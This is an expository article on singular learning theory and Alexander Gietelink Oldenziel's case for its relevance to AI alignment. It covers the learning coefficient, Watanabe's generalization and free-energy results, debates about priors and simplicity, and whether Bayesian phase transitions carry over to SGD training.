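# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on why singular learning theory matters for AI alignment

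## Singular models and the learning coefficient

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is the executive director of Iliad, a nonprofit that runs courses, fellowships and conferences on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. (His title comes from a 2026 hiring post by Iliad's director of education.) In *Singular Information Geometry*, a talk he gave in May 2021, he set out singular learning theory (SLT) and recommended it as a framework for machine learning. He later co-signed the announcement of a workshop, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023), which brought SLT specialists together with alignment researchers, first online and then in Berkeley. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) describes the hope behind the event, which was to understand what happens during learning well enough to align the resulting AI.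 He has since co-signed several posts for Timaeus, a research group whose agenda is based on SLT. He also helped start a yearly conference. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited researchers to the first one, and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026), the notice for the third, lists SLT first among its topics.

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over some twenty years. It concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over a model's possible parameter settings, updates it on data to get a posterior, and predicts by averaging over the posterior. The classical mathematics of this process assumes that exactly one parameter setting is best and that the fit worsens quadratically in every direction away from it. Neural networks generally break both assumptions. Watanabe worked out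 what replaces the classical results when these assumptions fail, and the answer depends on a single number, the learning coefficient λ.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d real parameters. The data come from an unknown true distribution q(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w lies from the truth:

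K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx

K(w) is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a network that predicts a number, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's function and the true one. So K is in effect the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the parameters) for unlimited data. A learner with n observations has only a sample version of K. Gietelink Oldenziel stresses early in the talk that minimizing the sample version is not the same as minimizing K, because of overfitting, and that this is why statistical learning is more than an optimization problem.

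The Fisher information matrix describes how sensitive the model's distribution is to small changes in the parameters. Its entry for parameters j and k is

Iⱼₖ(w) = ∫ p(x|w) · ∂log p(x|w)/∂wⱼ · ∂log p(x|w)/∂wₖ dx

At a parameter that reproduces the truth, the Fisher matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives of K (the Hessian), so it gives the curvature of K at its minimum. Gietelink Oldenziel's first example is a two-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean (a, b) and true mean (a₀, b₀). Here K = ½[(a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)²], which is a round bowl, and the Fisher matrix is the identity everywhere. An optimal parameter is degenerate if the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue there, which means that in some direction K rises more slowly than quadratically or does not rise at all.

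Gietelink Oldenziel defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite, and as singular otherwise. Much of textbook statistics holds only for regular models. The Cramér–Rao bound limits the precision of any unbiased estimator by the inverse of the Fisher matrix divided by n, and the standard theorem that the posterior approaches a normal distribution also requires that inverse, which doesn't exist when the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, cites this breakdown as one of the main reasons why classical theory often fails to explain the success of modern networks. Gietelink Oldenziel says that "almost every statistical model is singular", and lists mixtures of normal distributions, Boltzmann machines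 and hidden Markov models as well as neural networks.

### A network with two parameters

His example of a singular model is about the smallest network possible. It has one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

y = a·tanh(bx) + noise of variance 1

With this noise, each entry of the Fisher matrix is an average over the inputs of a product of two derivatives. The derivative with respect to a is tanh(bx), and the derivative with respect to b is a·x/cosh²(bx). The first is zero for every input when b = 0, and the second when a = 0. The matrix is therefore degenerate along both coordinate axes, where ab = 0, and at the origin every entry is zero.

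Suppose first that the true function is zero, so the outputs are pure noise. The network outputs zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the optimal parameters are the points on the two axes, which form a cross. Near the origin, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so K behaves like a²b² up to a constant factor.

The area where K ≤ ε measures how much room there is near the optimum. Take K = a²b² on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. Here K ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ √ε, so for a given a, |b| can be at most √ε/|a|, and b can take any value in its interval once |a| is below √ε. Integrating over a gives an area of 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which is about a third of the square at ε = 0.01 and 5.6% at ε = 0.0001. For the bowl K = a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, which covers 0.8% of the square at ε = 0.01 and 0.008% at ε = 0.0001.

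The learning coefficient is the exponent in this kind of shrinkage. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, a set of lectures, gives the general law. As ε goes to zero, the volume of the parameters with K ≤ ε behaves like

C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C, where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. A bowl in d dimensions has a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), hence λ = d/2, and a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1. When K is a product of powers of the coordinates, λ is one divided by the largest power, and m counts the coordinates that reach it. For a²b² this gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, in agreement with the area above, whose leading part is √ε times log(1/ε).

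The same exponent can be defined around a single optimal parameter, where SLT researchers call it the local learning coefficient. The global λ is the smallest of the local ones. On either axis of the cross, away from the origin, K is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other, so the local value is again 1/2, but without the logarithm, which comes from the crossing point. Doubling λ gives a rough effective number of parameters. For the zero function this number is one, although the network has two parameters.

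If the true function is instead tanh(x), exactly two settings reproduce it, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because tanh is odd. Around each of them K is an ordinary bowl, and λ is 1 again. The architecture is the same as before, so the change in λ comes from the true function. Pepin Lehalleur regards this dependence as a strength of the theory, since the same model does generalize differently on different problems, but also as a practical nuisance, since nobody knows the true function in advance.

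This case is also a counterexample to a claim in the 2021 slides, where Gietelink Oldenziel gives λ = d/2 for regular models and λ < d/2 for singular ones. His own network is singular by his definition whatever the truth is, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function and the Fisher matrix is degenerate on the axes. Yet λ = d/2 when the truth is tanh(x). In general, λ ≤ d/2. The inequality is strict only if there is degeneracy at an optimal parameter, so degeneracy elsewhere in the parameter space is not enough.

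Some architectures meet that condition whatever the true function is. In the linear network y = abx, doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, so each optimal parameter lies on a curve of equally good ones. λ is therefore 1/2 whether or not the true slope is zero. The tanh network has no such continuous symmetry away from the axes, and its λ is lower only when a simpler network could express the true function.

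### Watanabe's two results

The first result concerns prediction. Let the learner average the model's distributions over the posterior, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to this averaged prediction. Its expected value over data sets of size n is

λ/n + terms that vanish faster than 1/n

This quantity, the expected Bayesian generalization error, is d/(2n) for a regular model, so each additional parameter increases it. For a singular model it is λ/n. With n = 1,000 observations, the tanh network has an expected error of about 0.0005 if the truth is the zero function and 0.001 if the truth is tanh(x). The talk also gives a result for maximum likelihood, which picks the single parameter setting that fits the data best. Its error falls as C/n, but C exceeds λ in singular cases, so averaging over the posterior gives a lower expected error.

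The second result concerns the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. Lower is better. For large n,

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per observation at an optimal parameter. (The full formula also contains −(m − 1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded.) The term nL measures fit, and λ log n is the price of complexity. At n = 1,000 that price is about 3.5 for the zero function and 6.9 for tanh(x).

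The volume law explains the λ log n term in the free energy. After n observations, the posterior weight of a parameter is roughly its prior weight times e^(−nK), so parameters with K well above 1/n have negligible weight. The remaining share of the prior is the volume at ε = 1/n, which is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. The same term accounts for the generalization error of about λ/n. On average, that error equals the rise in free energy from one more observation, after subtracting the unavoidable randomness of the data, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is close to λ/n. The theory arrives at phase transitions by applying the free energy formula to separate regions of the parameter space and comparing them.

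Both theorems assume that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. They also assume that the model is realizable, meaning that some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, and that its distributions depend analytically on the parameters, meaning that they can be written locally as convergent power series. The prior must be positive at the optimal parameters.

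The last condition rules out a prior that appears in the 2021 talk. Gietelink Oldenziel introduces the Jeffreys prior, the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, because it does not depend on how one parameterizes the model. That determinant is zero at every degenerate parameter, so for the tanh network with the zero function as truth, the Jeffreys prior is zero on the entire cross. Measured by this prior, the volume near the optimum shrinks in proportion to ε again, and the advantage over a regular model disappears.

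Realizability and analyticity cause more trouble in practice. If no parameter matches the true distribution, the formulas can fail, and Watanabe's extension to that case needs a further assumption about the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. The function tanh is analytic, but the rectified linear unit, max(x, 0), which many networks use instead, is not. According to Pepin Lehalleur, researchers usually set this issue aside and treat such networks as close enough to analytic, which seems to work. The theorems also concern large n. Watanabe's proofs yield bounds for every n, but as of 2024 Pepin Lehalleur knew of no one who had applied them.

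### What resolution of singularities does

For a²b², one can read λ off the exponents. Near a general singular point, K may be much more complicated, with no obvious coordinates in which to integrate. Watanabe handles this with a theorem of the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees a new space that maps onto the old parameter space and differs from it only over the optimal set. The new space has local coordinates in which K is a product of powers of the coordinates times a factor that is never zero. The factor by which the map stretches volume takes the same form. Each coordinate that appears in K with power k and in the stretching factor with power h gives a ratio (h + 1)/k. λ is the smallest of these ratios, so it is always rational.

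The basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions through it. For the bowl K = a² + b², we substitute a = u and b = uv, so that v records the direction. Then K = u²(1 + v²), and the area element da·db becomes |u|·du·dv. The coordinate u has k = 2 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the value already found from the area of a disc.

This part of the argument predates Watanabe, who extended it to handle randomness in the data. The sample version of K, which is calculated from data, fluctuates around the true one, and in the original coordinates those fluctuations are hard to control near a singularity. Watanabe divided them by the square root of K and showed that, on the resolved space, the result converges to a well-behaved Gaussian process as n grows. This allows the calculation for the true K to carry over to real data.

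### Finding λ in practice

Gietelink Oldenziel closed the 2021 talk by noting that λ is difficult to calculate for large neural networks and asking whether their compositional structure might help. Exact values are known for a few model families, including several kinds of mixture, hidden Markov models and deep linear networks, which Miki Aoyagi solved. For other models, researchers estimate λ. Pepin Lehalleur presents a method by Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei that starts from one parameter setting w*, such as a trained network. It samples nearby settings from a posterior in which the usual weight of the data is multiplied by 1/log n. It then subtracts the lowest loss among the samples from their average loss, multiplies the difference by n and divides by log n. If w* is optimal, theory predicts that the difference times n will be about λ log n, so the result estimates the local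 learning coefficient.

Zach Furman and Lau tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's theorem gives the correct value, and Pepin Lehalleur concluded from the comparison that the estimator works. However, the guarantee covers only optimal parameters, and a trained network may not be at an optimum. Away from the optimum, the estimates still behave like a consistent measure of complexity, but in 2024 Pepin Lehalleur listed what they measure geometrically as an open question.

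## Generalization, simplicity and the dispute over the prior

Gietelink Oldenziel's case for SLT as a theory of deep learning begins with a failed prediction. In a comment on another researcher's work, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that classical learning theory predicts that neural networks should overfit, that they don't, and that SLT is the correct way to understand this. With the steps he supplies elsewhere, the argument runs as follows:

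1. Classical theory predicts that a model with far more parameters than it needs will fit the noise in its training data and do badly on new data.
2. Large neural networks have far more parameters than they need, yet they do well on new data.
3. Neural networks are singular models.
4. In singular models, the learning coefficient λ sets the expected generalization error, and the number of parameters does not.
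5. SLT is therefore the right account of why networks generalize.

How much this proves depends on what one means by classical theory. If it means the rule for regular models, where the expected error is d/(2n), the argument works directly, because SLT replaces d/2 with λ. But classical theory also includes Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory, which measures a model by the variety of functions it can express. Two parameter settings that compute the same function count once, so degeneracy doesn't affect this measure. VC bounds fail for large networks because they have to hold for every function the network could have learned, including functions that fit random labels. SLT avoids this problem by averaging over a posterior, which has little to do with singularities.

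The last step also assumes that λ is small. The general theory guarantees only that λ ≤ d/2. For a network with a billion parameters, λ could be as high as 500 million, and the expected error would then be no better than the classical one. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay by a participant in the 2023 workshop, denies that SLT explains generalization in neural networks at all. A discussion on the forum LessWrong in April 2024 examined the problem further and eventually led Gietelink Oldenziel to change his view of what the theory is about.

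### More than the breadth of optima

The discussion began with a request for examples of discoveries that nobody else had been close to making, and one participant proposed Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT). A user called tailcalled asked whether SLT was just another way of talking about the breadth of optima, the older idea that networks generalize when training ends in a wide, flat region of the loss landscape. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that it was, but only in the sense that Newton's law of gravitation is another way of talking about things falling down. When tailcalled asked if he meant the comparison, he joked about his own hubris and then said yes. He explained that Watanabe had proved that the exponent describing the breadth of an optimum, λ, also gives the leading terms of the generalization error and the free energy. He added that researchers could calculate λ exactly for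 many models and estimate it at scale for others.

He also said that a little SLT protects a reader against many wrong theories of deep learning, and he singled out those that rely on the Laplace approximation. This method replaces K near an optimum with a quadratic bowl that has the same second derivatives, and uses the bowl's volume. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the bowl has infinite volume. Counting only the directions with nonzero curvature, and halving the count to get the exponent, does not always fix this. For K = a²b², all second derivatives vanish where the two axes cross, so the count gives an exponent of 0 there, while the correct exponent is 1/2.

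Another participant had once hoped to estimate the volume of such regions from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and credited SLT with showing that this does not work in general. But the participant had a reservation about λ, because it describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero, whereas a network trained on finite data has a finite tolerance. They thought it would be better to count the floating-point settings whose loss is below that tolerance, if anyone could do it. The difference can be considerable, as it is for the two-parameter network. The formula for the area around the cross gives an effective exponent of about 0.35 at ε = 0.01 and only 0.41 at ε = 0.0001. Because of the logarithm, the exponent approaches its theoretical value of 0.5 very slowly.

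### Where the prior comes in

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, raised a more basic objection. As he recalled, the derivation that links λ to generalization resembles that of the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a regular model by its fit plus a penalty of (d/2) log n. He had a low opinion of the criterion's derivation. A model with k parameters of 32 bits each has 2^(32k) possible settings. If every setting is a separate hypothesis and the prior is uniform, each hypothesis starts with a probability of 2^(−32k), and if only one fits the data, the model as a whole gets almost no credit. In Bushnaq's view, the penalty on parameters shows only that this is a terrible prior.

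Bushnaq added that SLT extends the derivation to models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. A function can then start with a reasonable share of the prior even when the number of settings is astronomical. This makes a neural network's prior less absurd than it looked, but he said SLT does not explain why random weights in a transformer should be a decent first guess at how the world works.

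Gietelink Oldenziel first replied that the central insight of SLT is not about priors, since λ is the same for every prior that is positive at the optimal parameters, which is a weak condition. If the prior density near these parameters lies between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, then the prior probability of the region where K ≤ ε lies between c₁ times and c₂ times the region's volume. Constant factors do not change the exponent λ, and they change the free energy only by a bounded amount, which is negligible next to λ log n for large n.

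This is correct, and it is compatible with Bushnaq's objection. Gietelink Oldenziel meant the density over parameters, while Bushnaq meant the distribution over functions that this density implies. A uniform density over parameters can imply an extremely uneven distribution over functions. In the earlier example with ε = 0.0001, the region around the zero function has about 700 times the area of an ordinary bowl, so a uniform prior favours the zero function by that factor before any data arrive. Another smooth, positive density would change that factor somewhat, but the ratio would still grow without limit as ε shrinks.

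Bushnaq also denied that the condition on the prior is weak. If every parameter setting computed a different function, any prior that met the condition would be one of the badly spread priors he had complained about. The Jeffreys prior from Gietelink Oldenziel's 2021 talk supports his point, because it cancels the advantage of the zero function. Choosing a smooth, positive density over weights therefore already favours degenerate functions.

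They also disagreed about symmetry. Gietelink Oldenziel said it was a common misconception that SLT is just the observation that several settings can compute the same function. He said researchers understood such symmetries well without SLT, and he was more interested in the local structure of singularities and the phase transitions it causes during training. Bushnaq answered that he meant that some regions of the parameter space contain many more equivalent settings than others, not the generic symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units, that apply throughout the space. The two-parameter network has both kinds. Reversing the signs of a and b gives every nonzero function a second setting, which favours none of them over the others, but every setting on the cross computes the zero function.

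### The padding argument

Gietelink Oldenziel later edited his reply to say that he had changed his mind, partly under Bushnaq's influence. He now thought that the essential point of SLT was a link between the uniform prior over codes and the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ). The two priors are roughly equivalent because a long code can be degenerate, with parts that make no difference. On this view, SLT is a way to study the phenomenon quantitatively, especially in models with continuous parameters.

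His reason was Bushnaq's padding argument. Suppose a machine runs programs of exactly 100 bits, all equally probable. If a 20-bit program can compute a function, any 100-bit program that starts with those 20 bits and ignores the rest computes the same function. Leaving aside the few bits needed to mark where the working part ends, that makes 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ programs, a share of 2⁻²⁰ or about one in a million. For a function that needs 40 bits, padding yields 2⁶⁰ programs, a share of 2⁻⁴⁰. The simpler function is therefore about a million times as probable, even though the prior is uniform over programs. In the two-parameter network, b is padding whenever a = 0, because it can then take any value without changing the function.

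Bushnaq had put the argument as a question in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, using the example of a 1,000-bit program padded to 2,000 bits. One reader objected that a longer program can be padded too, so the ratio between the two hypotheses stays the same. Another pointed out that the Solomonoff prior already penalizes each padded version for its length, which leaves the total almost unchanged. Both objections are right about the Solomonoff prior, which does not count simplicity twice. But Bushnaq was mainly interested in a prior that sets a maximum length and has no penalty for length. Under that prior, a short program has more room for padding than a long one, so a preference for simplicity appears without being built in.

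Padding gives only a lower bound. A function with a short program must have a large share, but a function with no short program could also have a large share if a great many long programs compute it. Leonid Levin's 1974 coding theorem rules this out for finite strings. Let P(x) be the probability that a universal machine outputs the string x when its program is a sequence of coin flips, and let K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. (This K is unrelated to the divergence K(w).) The theorem states that P(x) and 2^(−K(x)) agree up to a constant factor. It requires programs that mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another.

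Leon Lang gives an elementary proof in a post written in collaboration with Iliad. To show that a probable string must have a short program, he runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability found so far for each output. Whenever the total for x passes a new threshold 2^(−k), the procedure gives x a codeword of about k bits. The probabilities sum to at most one, so there are enough codewords. A fixed program can decode any codeword by repeating the procedure, so that program and the codeword together describe x in −log₂ P(x) bits plus a constant.

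But a network learns a function, and the proof breaks down for functions. Lang explains why in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, which he wrote after Gietelink Oldenziel asked him about the simplicity of the functions that networks learn. The procedure has to recognize when a program has produced x. If x is a string, it can wait for the output, but if x is a function on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program computes it, so the procedure can't keep a running total. Lang concludes that the theorem probably fails for functions, unless someone finds an entirely different proof. Nate Soares had argued earlier, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, that having many codes is another way to be simple. Several commenters replied that his measure equals Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, but Lang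 thinks they were wrong.

On a fixed, finite list of inputs, a function's outputs form a string, so the theorem applies again and the difficulty is smaller. For functions in general, however, being computed by many parameter settings and having a short description may be different properties, and Gietelink Oldenziel's revised view depends on their being nearly the same. Lang has announced that the two of them are writing a post on the complexity of learned functions.

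### From programs to networks

Neural networks are not universal machines, since they have a fixed number of parameters and many run for a fixed number of steps. The padding argument therefore doesn't guarantee that a function with a short program leaves many of a network's parameters free. In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq sketched an argument that it does in transformers whose output is fed back in as input. Such a transformer can use a few of its layers to simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, and the others to store a program for it. A shorter program leaves more weights free, so a uniform prior over weights implies a prior that favours short programs. For networks that don't run in a loop, Bushnaq expected λ to be related to circuit size instead.

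In a reply to the sketch, someone, apparently Daniel Murfet, disputed the link between λ and program length. When the hypotheses form a countable list, as in Solomonoff's theory, program length enters through the prior weight chosen for each one. With continuous parameters, the choice of prior affects only a term that stays constant as n grows, while λ log n keeps increasing. Bushnaq answered that a uniform prior over the transformer's weights already brings in program length, so nobody has to add it by hand.

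By the end they agreed on more than they had at the start. Program length gives an upper bound on λ, after allowing for the simulator's own complexity and a constant factor. The actual value may be lower, because the network may have a simpler way to make the same predictions than simulating a program. In Bushnaq's construction at the time, the factor grew in proportion to the width of the network, which he considered very inefficient. He later published a fuller derivation, *From SLT to AIT*, where AIT stands for algorithmic information theory.

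If the link does hold, Bushnaq's original question becomes one about the Solomonoff prior, which has a partial answer. If a program of K bits generates the data, a Solomonoff predictor's total expected error is at most K·log 2, however long the sequence. Networks with a similar prior would do well, assuming the world's regularities have short programs. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the theory cannot justify a preference for simplicity, because what it treats as simplicity is really a specific assumption that the data come from an effective (roughly, computable) process. Padding can explain why networks favour simple functions, but it does not explain why those functions tend to be true.

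### Simple without being short

Murfet had already warned against equating λ with description length in *Simple versus Short* (2024). His example is a universal machine that sometimes misreads the code it is running. The probability of misreading each symbol becomes a continuous parameter, and λ depends on how fast the predictions get worse as these probabilities rise from zero. In the simplest singular models, every parameter in use adds 1/2 to λ. A symbol adds less if the computation can recover from misreading it, because the loss then rises with a higher power of the misreading probability. If the loss rises with the fourth power instead of the square, the symbol adds 1/4.

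Two programs of the same length and accuracy can therefore differ in λ, and the posterior will favour the one that corrects its own errors. A program can do this by running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote. Murfet called the analysis preliminary and did not know whether neural network training also favours such programs. He also cautioned against assuming a basic connection between λ and description length before anyone had worked out the theory for singular models.

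Murfet and four co-authors supplied such a theory the following year. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, start from the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that allows the shortest message. A sender first transmits a probability distribution and then the data, encoded with that distribution. Sender and receiver share a network architecture and a finite grid of distributions, spaced about 1/n apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The code for each distribution is shorter the more parameter volume lies near it. With this code, the message exceeds the best possible length by

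λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

which is the complexity penalty in Watanabe's free energy. The proof assumes independent data, a realizable truth and probabilities bounded away from zero.

So λ is a description length, but in a language that the architecture defines. Volume shrinks like ε^λ, so each halving of the tolerance ε adds about λ bits. This fits Murfet's example, since a symbol protected against errors needs less precision. The theorem doesn't settle Bushnaq's question, because it holds whether or not the architecture's language suits the world.

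Urdshals and colleagues also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same data in the same order. They took models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. A rough volume argument predicts that the bits needed per parameter are proportional to λ/d. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, this smallest number was nearly linear in the estimated λ, with R² of 0.98 or more.

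The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fits leave out some checkpoints and both quantities increase during training, so they would correlate to some extent even if neither depended on the other. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against training steps gives similar curves. They also describe the relation as linear both in the number of values and in bits, the logarithm of that number, but the volume argument supports only linearity in bits. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When they approximated weight matrices by smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed λ but levelled off late in training for the largest model. The results from removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ.

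The experiment is also relevant to Gietelink Oldenziel's claim that λ can be estimated at scale. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on one H200 GPU, so the calculation is feasible. But the sampler was unstable on these models at the only setting with a theoretical justification, a factor of 1/log n, and the estimates vary with the setting used instead. Urdshals and colleagues expect their estimates to differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers.

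## Phase transitions and the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD

Gietelink Oldenziel called phase transitions during training the most important insight of SLT and said the idea appears near the end of Watanabe's second textbook. Watanabe's transitions happen to a Bayesian posterior as the number of examples grows, but networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a single parameter setting step by step.

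### How a transition follows from the free energy

Take two regions of the parameter space. The free energy formula applies to each of them separately, with the region's own lowest loss and its own learning coefficient:

F₁ ≈ nL₁ + λ₁ log n

F₂ ≈ nL₂ + λ₂ log n

A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lower free energy has more of the probability. Suppose region 1 has the higher loss and the lower λ. The posterior favours region 2 once

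n(L₁ − L₂) > (λ₂ − λ₁) log n

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only with its logarithm, so region 2 becomes more probable once n is large enough. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a λ gap of 5, this happens near n = 4,170. If there are only these two regions, region 2 has about 5% of the probability at n = 3,840 and about 95% at n = 4,500. The learner's typical parameters therefore move from region 1 to region 2 while the data set grows by about a sixth.

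If region 2 had both the lower loss and the lower λ, the posterior would favor it from the start and there would be no switch. If the losses are equal, the posterior favors the region with the lower λ. Region 1 cannot contain the true distribution, because its lowest loss is above the overall minimum, so the argument relies on Watanabe's extension to unrealizable cases. Gietelink Oldenziel regarded that extension as the key to the insight.

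The inequality leaves out terms that stay bounded as n grows, such as the prior weight of each region, but these can matter at realistic sample sizes. If they put region 2 at a disadvantage of 5, the switch moves from 4,170 examples to about 4,730. They can even cause a jump by themselves. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* illustrates phase transitions with a one-parameter model whose posterior jumps between 10,000 and 11,000 examples. The better optimum has a lower λ as well as a lower loss, and the posterior reaches it late only because the prior gives it very little weight. A sudden jump therefore doesn't by itself show a trade-off between loss and λ.

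The neglected terms stay bounded as n grows, but they can grow without limit as the number of parameters increases. For a regular model they include half the sum of the logarithms of all d curvatures. If the typical curvature in one region is about seven times that in another, this adds roughly d to the difference in free energy, which for a large network can be as large as the λ log n term. Dmitry Vaintrob makes a general objection of this kind in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepting SLT as a rigorous account of Bayesian learning in a certain regime but arguing that finite data and high dimension limit its application to real networks. On this view, the field's experiments are valuable as thermodynamic interpretations of machine learning, but they do not validate SLT itself.

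### One path instead of a posterior

Posterior probability can shift from one region to another, however far apart they are, because the posterior covers all parameter settings at once. SGD starts from one random setting and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a few examples. It can reach a new region only by a continuous path, which a ridge of high loss may block. On a fixed training set, the number of examples n does not change during training, so a drop in loss at step 10,000 cannot be a phase transition in n.

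On one of the last slides of the 2021 talk, Gietelink Oldenziel asks why models with too many parameters work so well. He answers that λ is generally much smaller than d/2 and that existing techniques seem somehow to approximate the Bayesian predictive distribution. This is an observation about results rather than a theorem, and he does not derive it in the talk. The final slide leaves open whether Watanabe's error bound carries over even to variational methods, which are designed to approximate Bayesian prediction. Another difficulty in the talk is that SGD returns one parameter setting, whereas the λ/n error is for predictions averaged over the posterior.

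### A test with six features in a plane

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared Bayesian learning and SGD in a network small enough to study both. The network has 18 parameters and learns to compress six inputs, or features, into two numbers and then reconstruct the original six. Only one input is nonzero at a time. The network represents features as arrows in the plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. In the 5-gon, only five features have arrows, and the network outputs zero for the sixth. In the 5⁺-gon variant, it outputs the sixth feature's average value instead. In the 6-gon, all six features have arrows.

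The simplest of these solutions has the highest loss:

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The λ values come from counting free directions. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary without affecting the loss. The 6-gon fixes these three parameters, and each fixed parameter adds 1/2 to λ.

Chen and colleagues used a Monte Carlo method to sample from the Bayesian posterior, with ten data sets at each sample size n, and sorted the samples by polygon. The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about n = 600, and in the samples it moved between 600 and 700. Below n = 400 the sorting became unreliable, and they warn against reading much into the agreement there. So the asymptotic formula was accurate at a modest sample size, at least for a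 model with 18 parameters.

They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a 4-gon so that they would pass through several high-loss solutions. Another 400 started from posterior samples at n = 100. The loss curves had long plateaus at the values of the known polygon solutions. Between plateaus, the loss dropped and the estimated λ rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

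Chen and colleagues never saw an SGD run move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the transition that the posterior had shown most clearly, though they allow that it may happen with low probability at each step. The longest sequence they list ends at the 5⁺-gon, which has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so the posterior should favour the 6-gon at n = 1,000. In this model, SGD visits solutions that are also important in the posterior but does not end up where the posterior has most of its probability, which is evidence against a literal reading of the 2021 remark.

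Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It states that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. SGD can still miss Bayesian transitions. Since SGD transitions lower the loss, the main way the hypothesis could fail is if λ did not rise. The estimated λ rose in every transition they observed, and their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two, for which it was inconclusive. Murfet, a coauthor, said in a forum reply that the link is probably easier to establish than people think, depending on what counts as established.

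One reason may be that the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. If the second solution has lower loss and higher λ, the inequality holds for some n, but that n need not be near the training set size. For the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, the two leading terms predict a Bayesian switch well above 1,000 examples, yet SGD made the move with 1,000. We therefore can't infer from a Bayesian counterpart whether or when SGD will change solutions.

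### When SGD resembles sampling

In theory, SGD could still sample from the posterior within the region it has reached. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this idea to study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later generalizes. With small steps and batches much smaller than the data set, SGD approximates Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. If that process runs long enough, it samples from a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than usual. A higher learning rate raises the temperature and a larger batch lowers it. The derivation also assumes that the covariance of the gradient noise changes slowly across the parameter space.

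How the noise varies by direction also matters. In a direction where the loss rises as ½hw², with curvature h, the posterior has variance 1/(nh), so it spreads out more where the loss is flatter. SGD does the same if its noise is equally strong in every direction. But if the model matches the true distribution, the gradient noise at the optimum has variance h/B for batches of size B, because the curvature and the variance of a single example's gradient both equal the Fisher information. With learning rate η, SGD then settles to a variance of about η/(2B), whatever the curvature. It therefore lacks the extra spread in flat directions that gives degenerate regions their advantage in the posterior.

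*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes SLT as exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly" for SGD. It adds that SGD and Bayesian learning are closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. But for plain gradient descent, that derivation uses a Gaussian of fixed width and evaluates the loss only at its centre, so it cannot account for one optimum having more volume around it than another.

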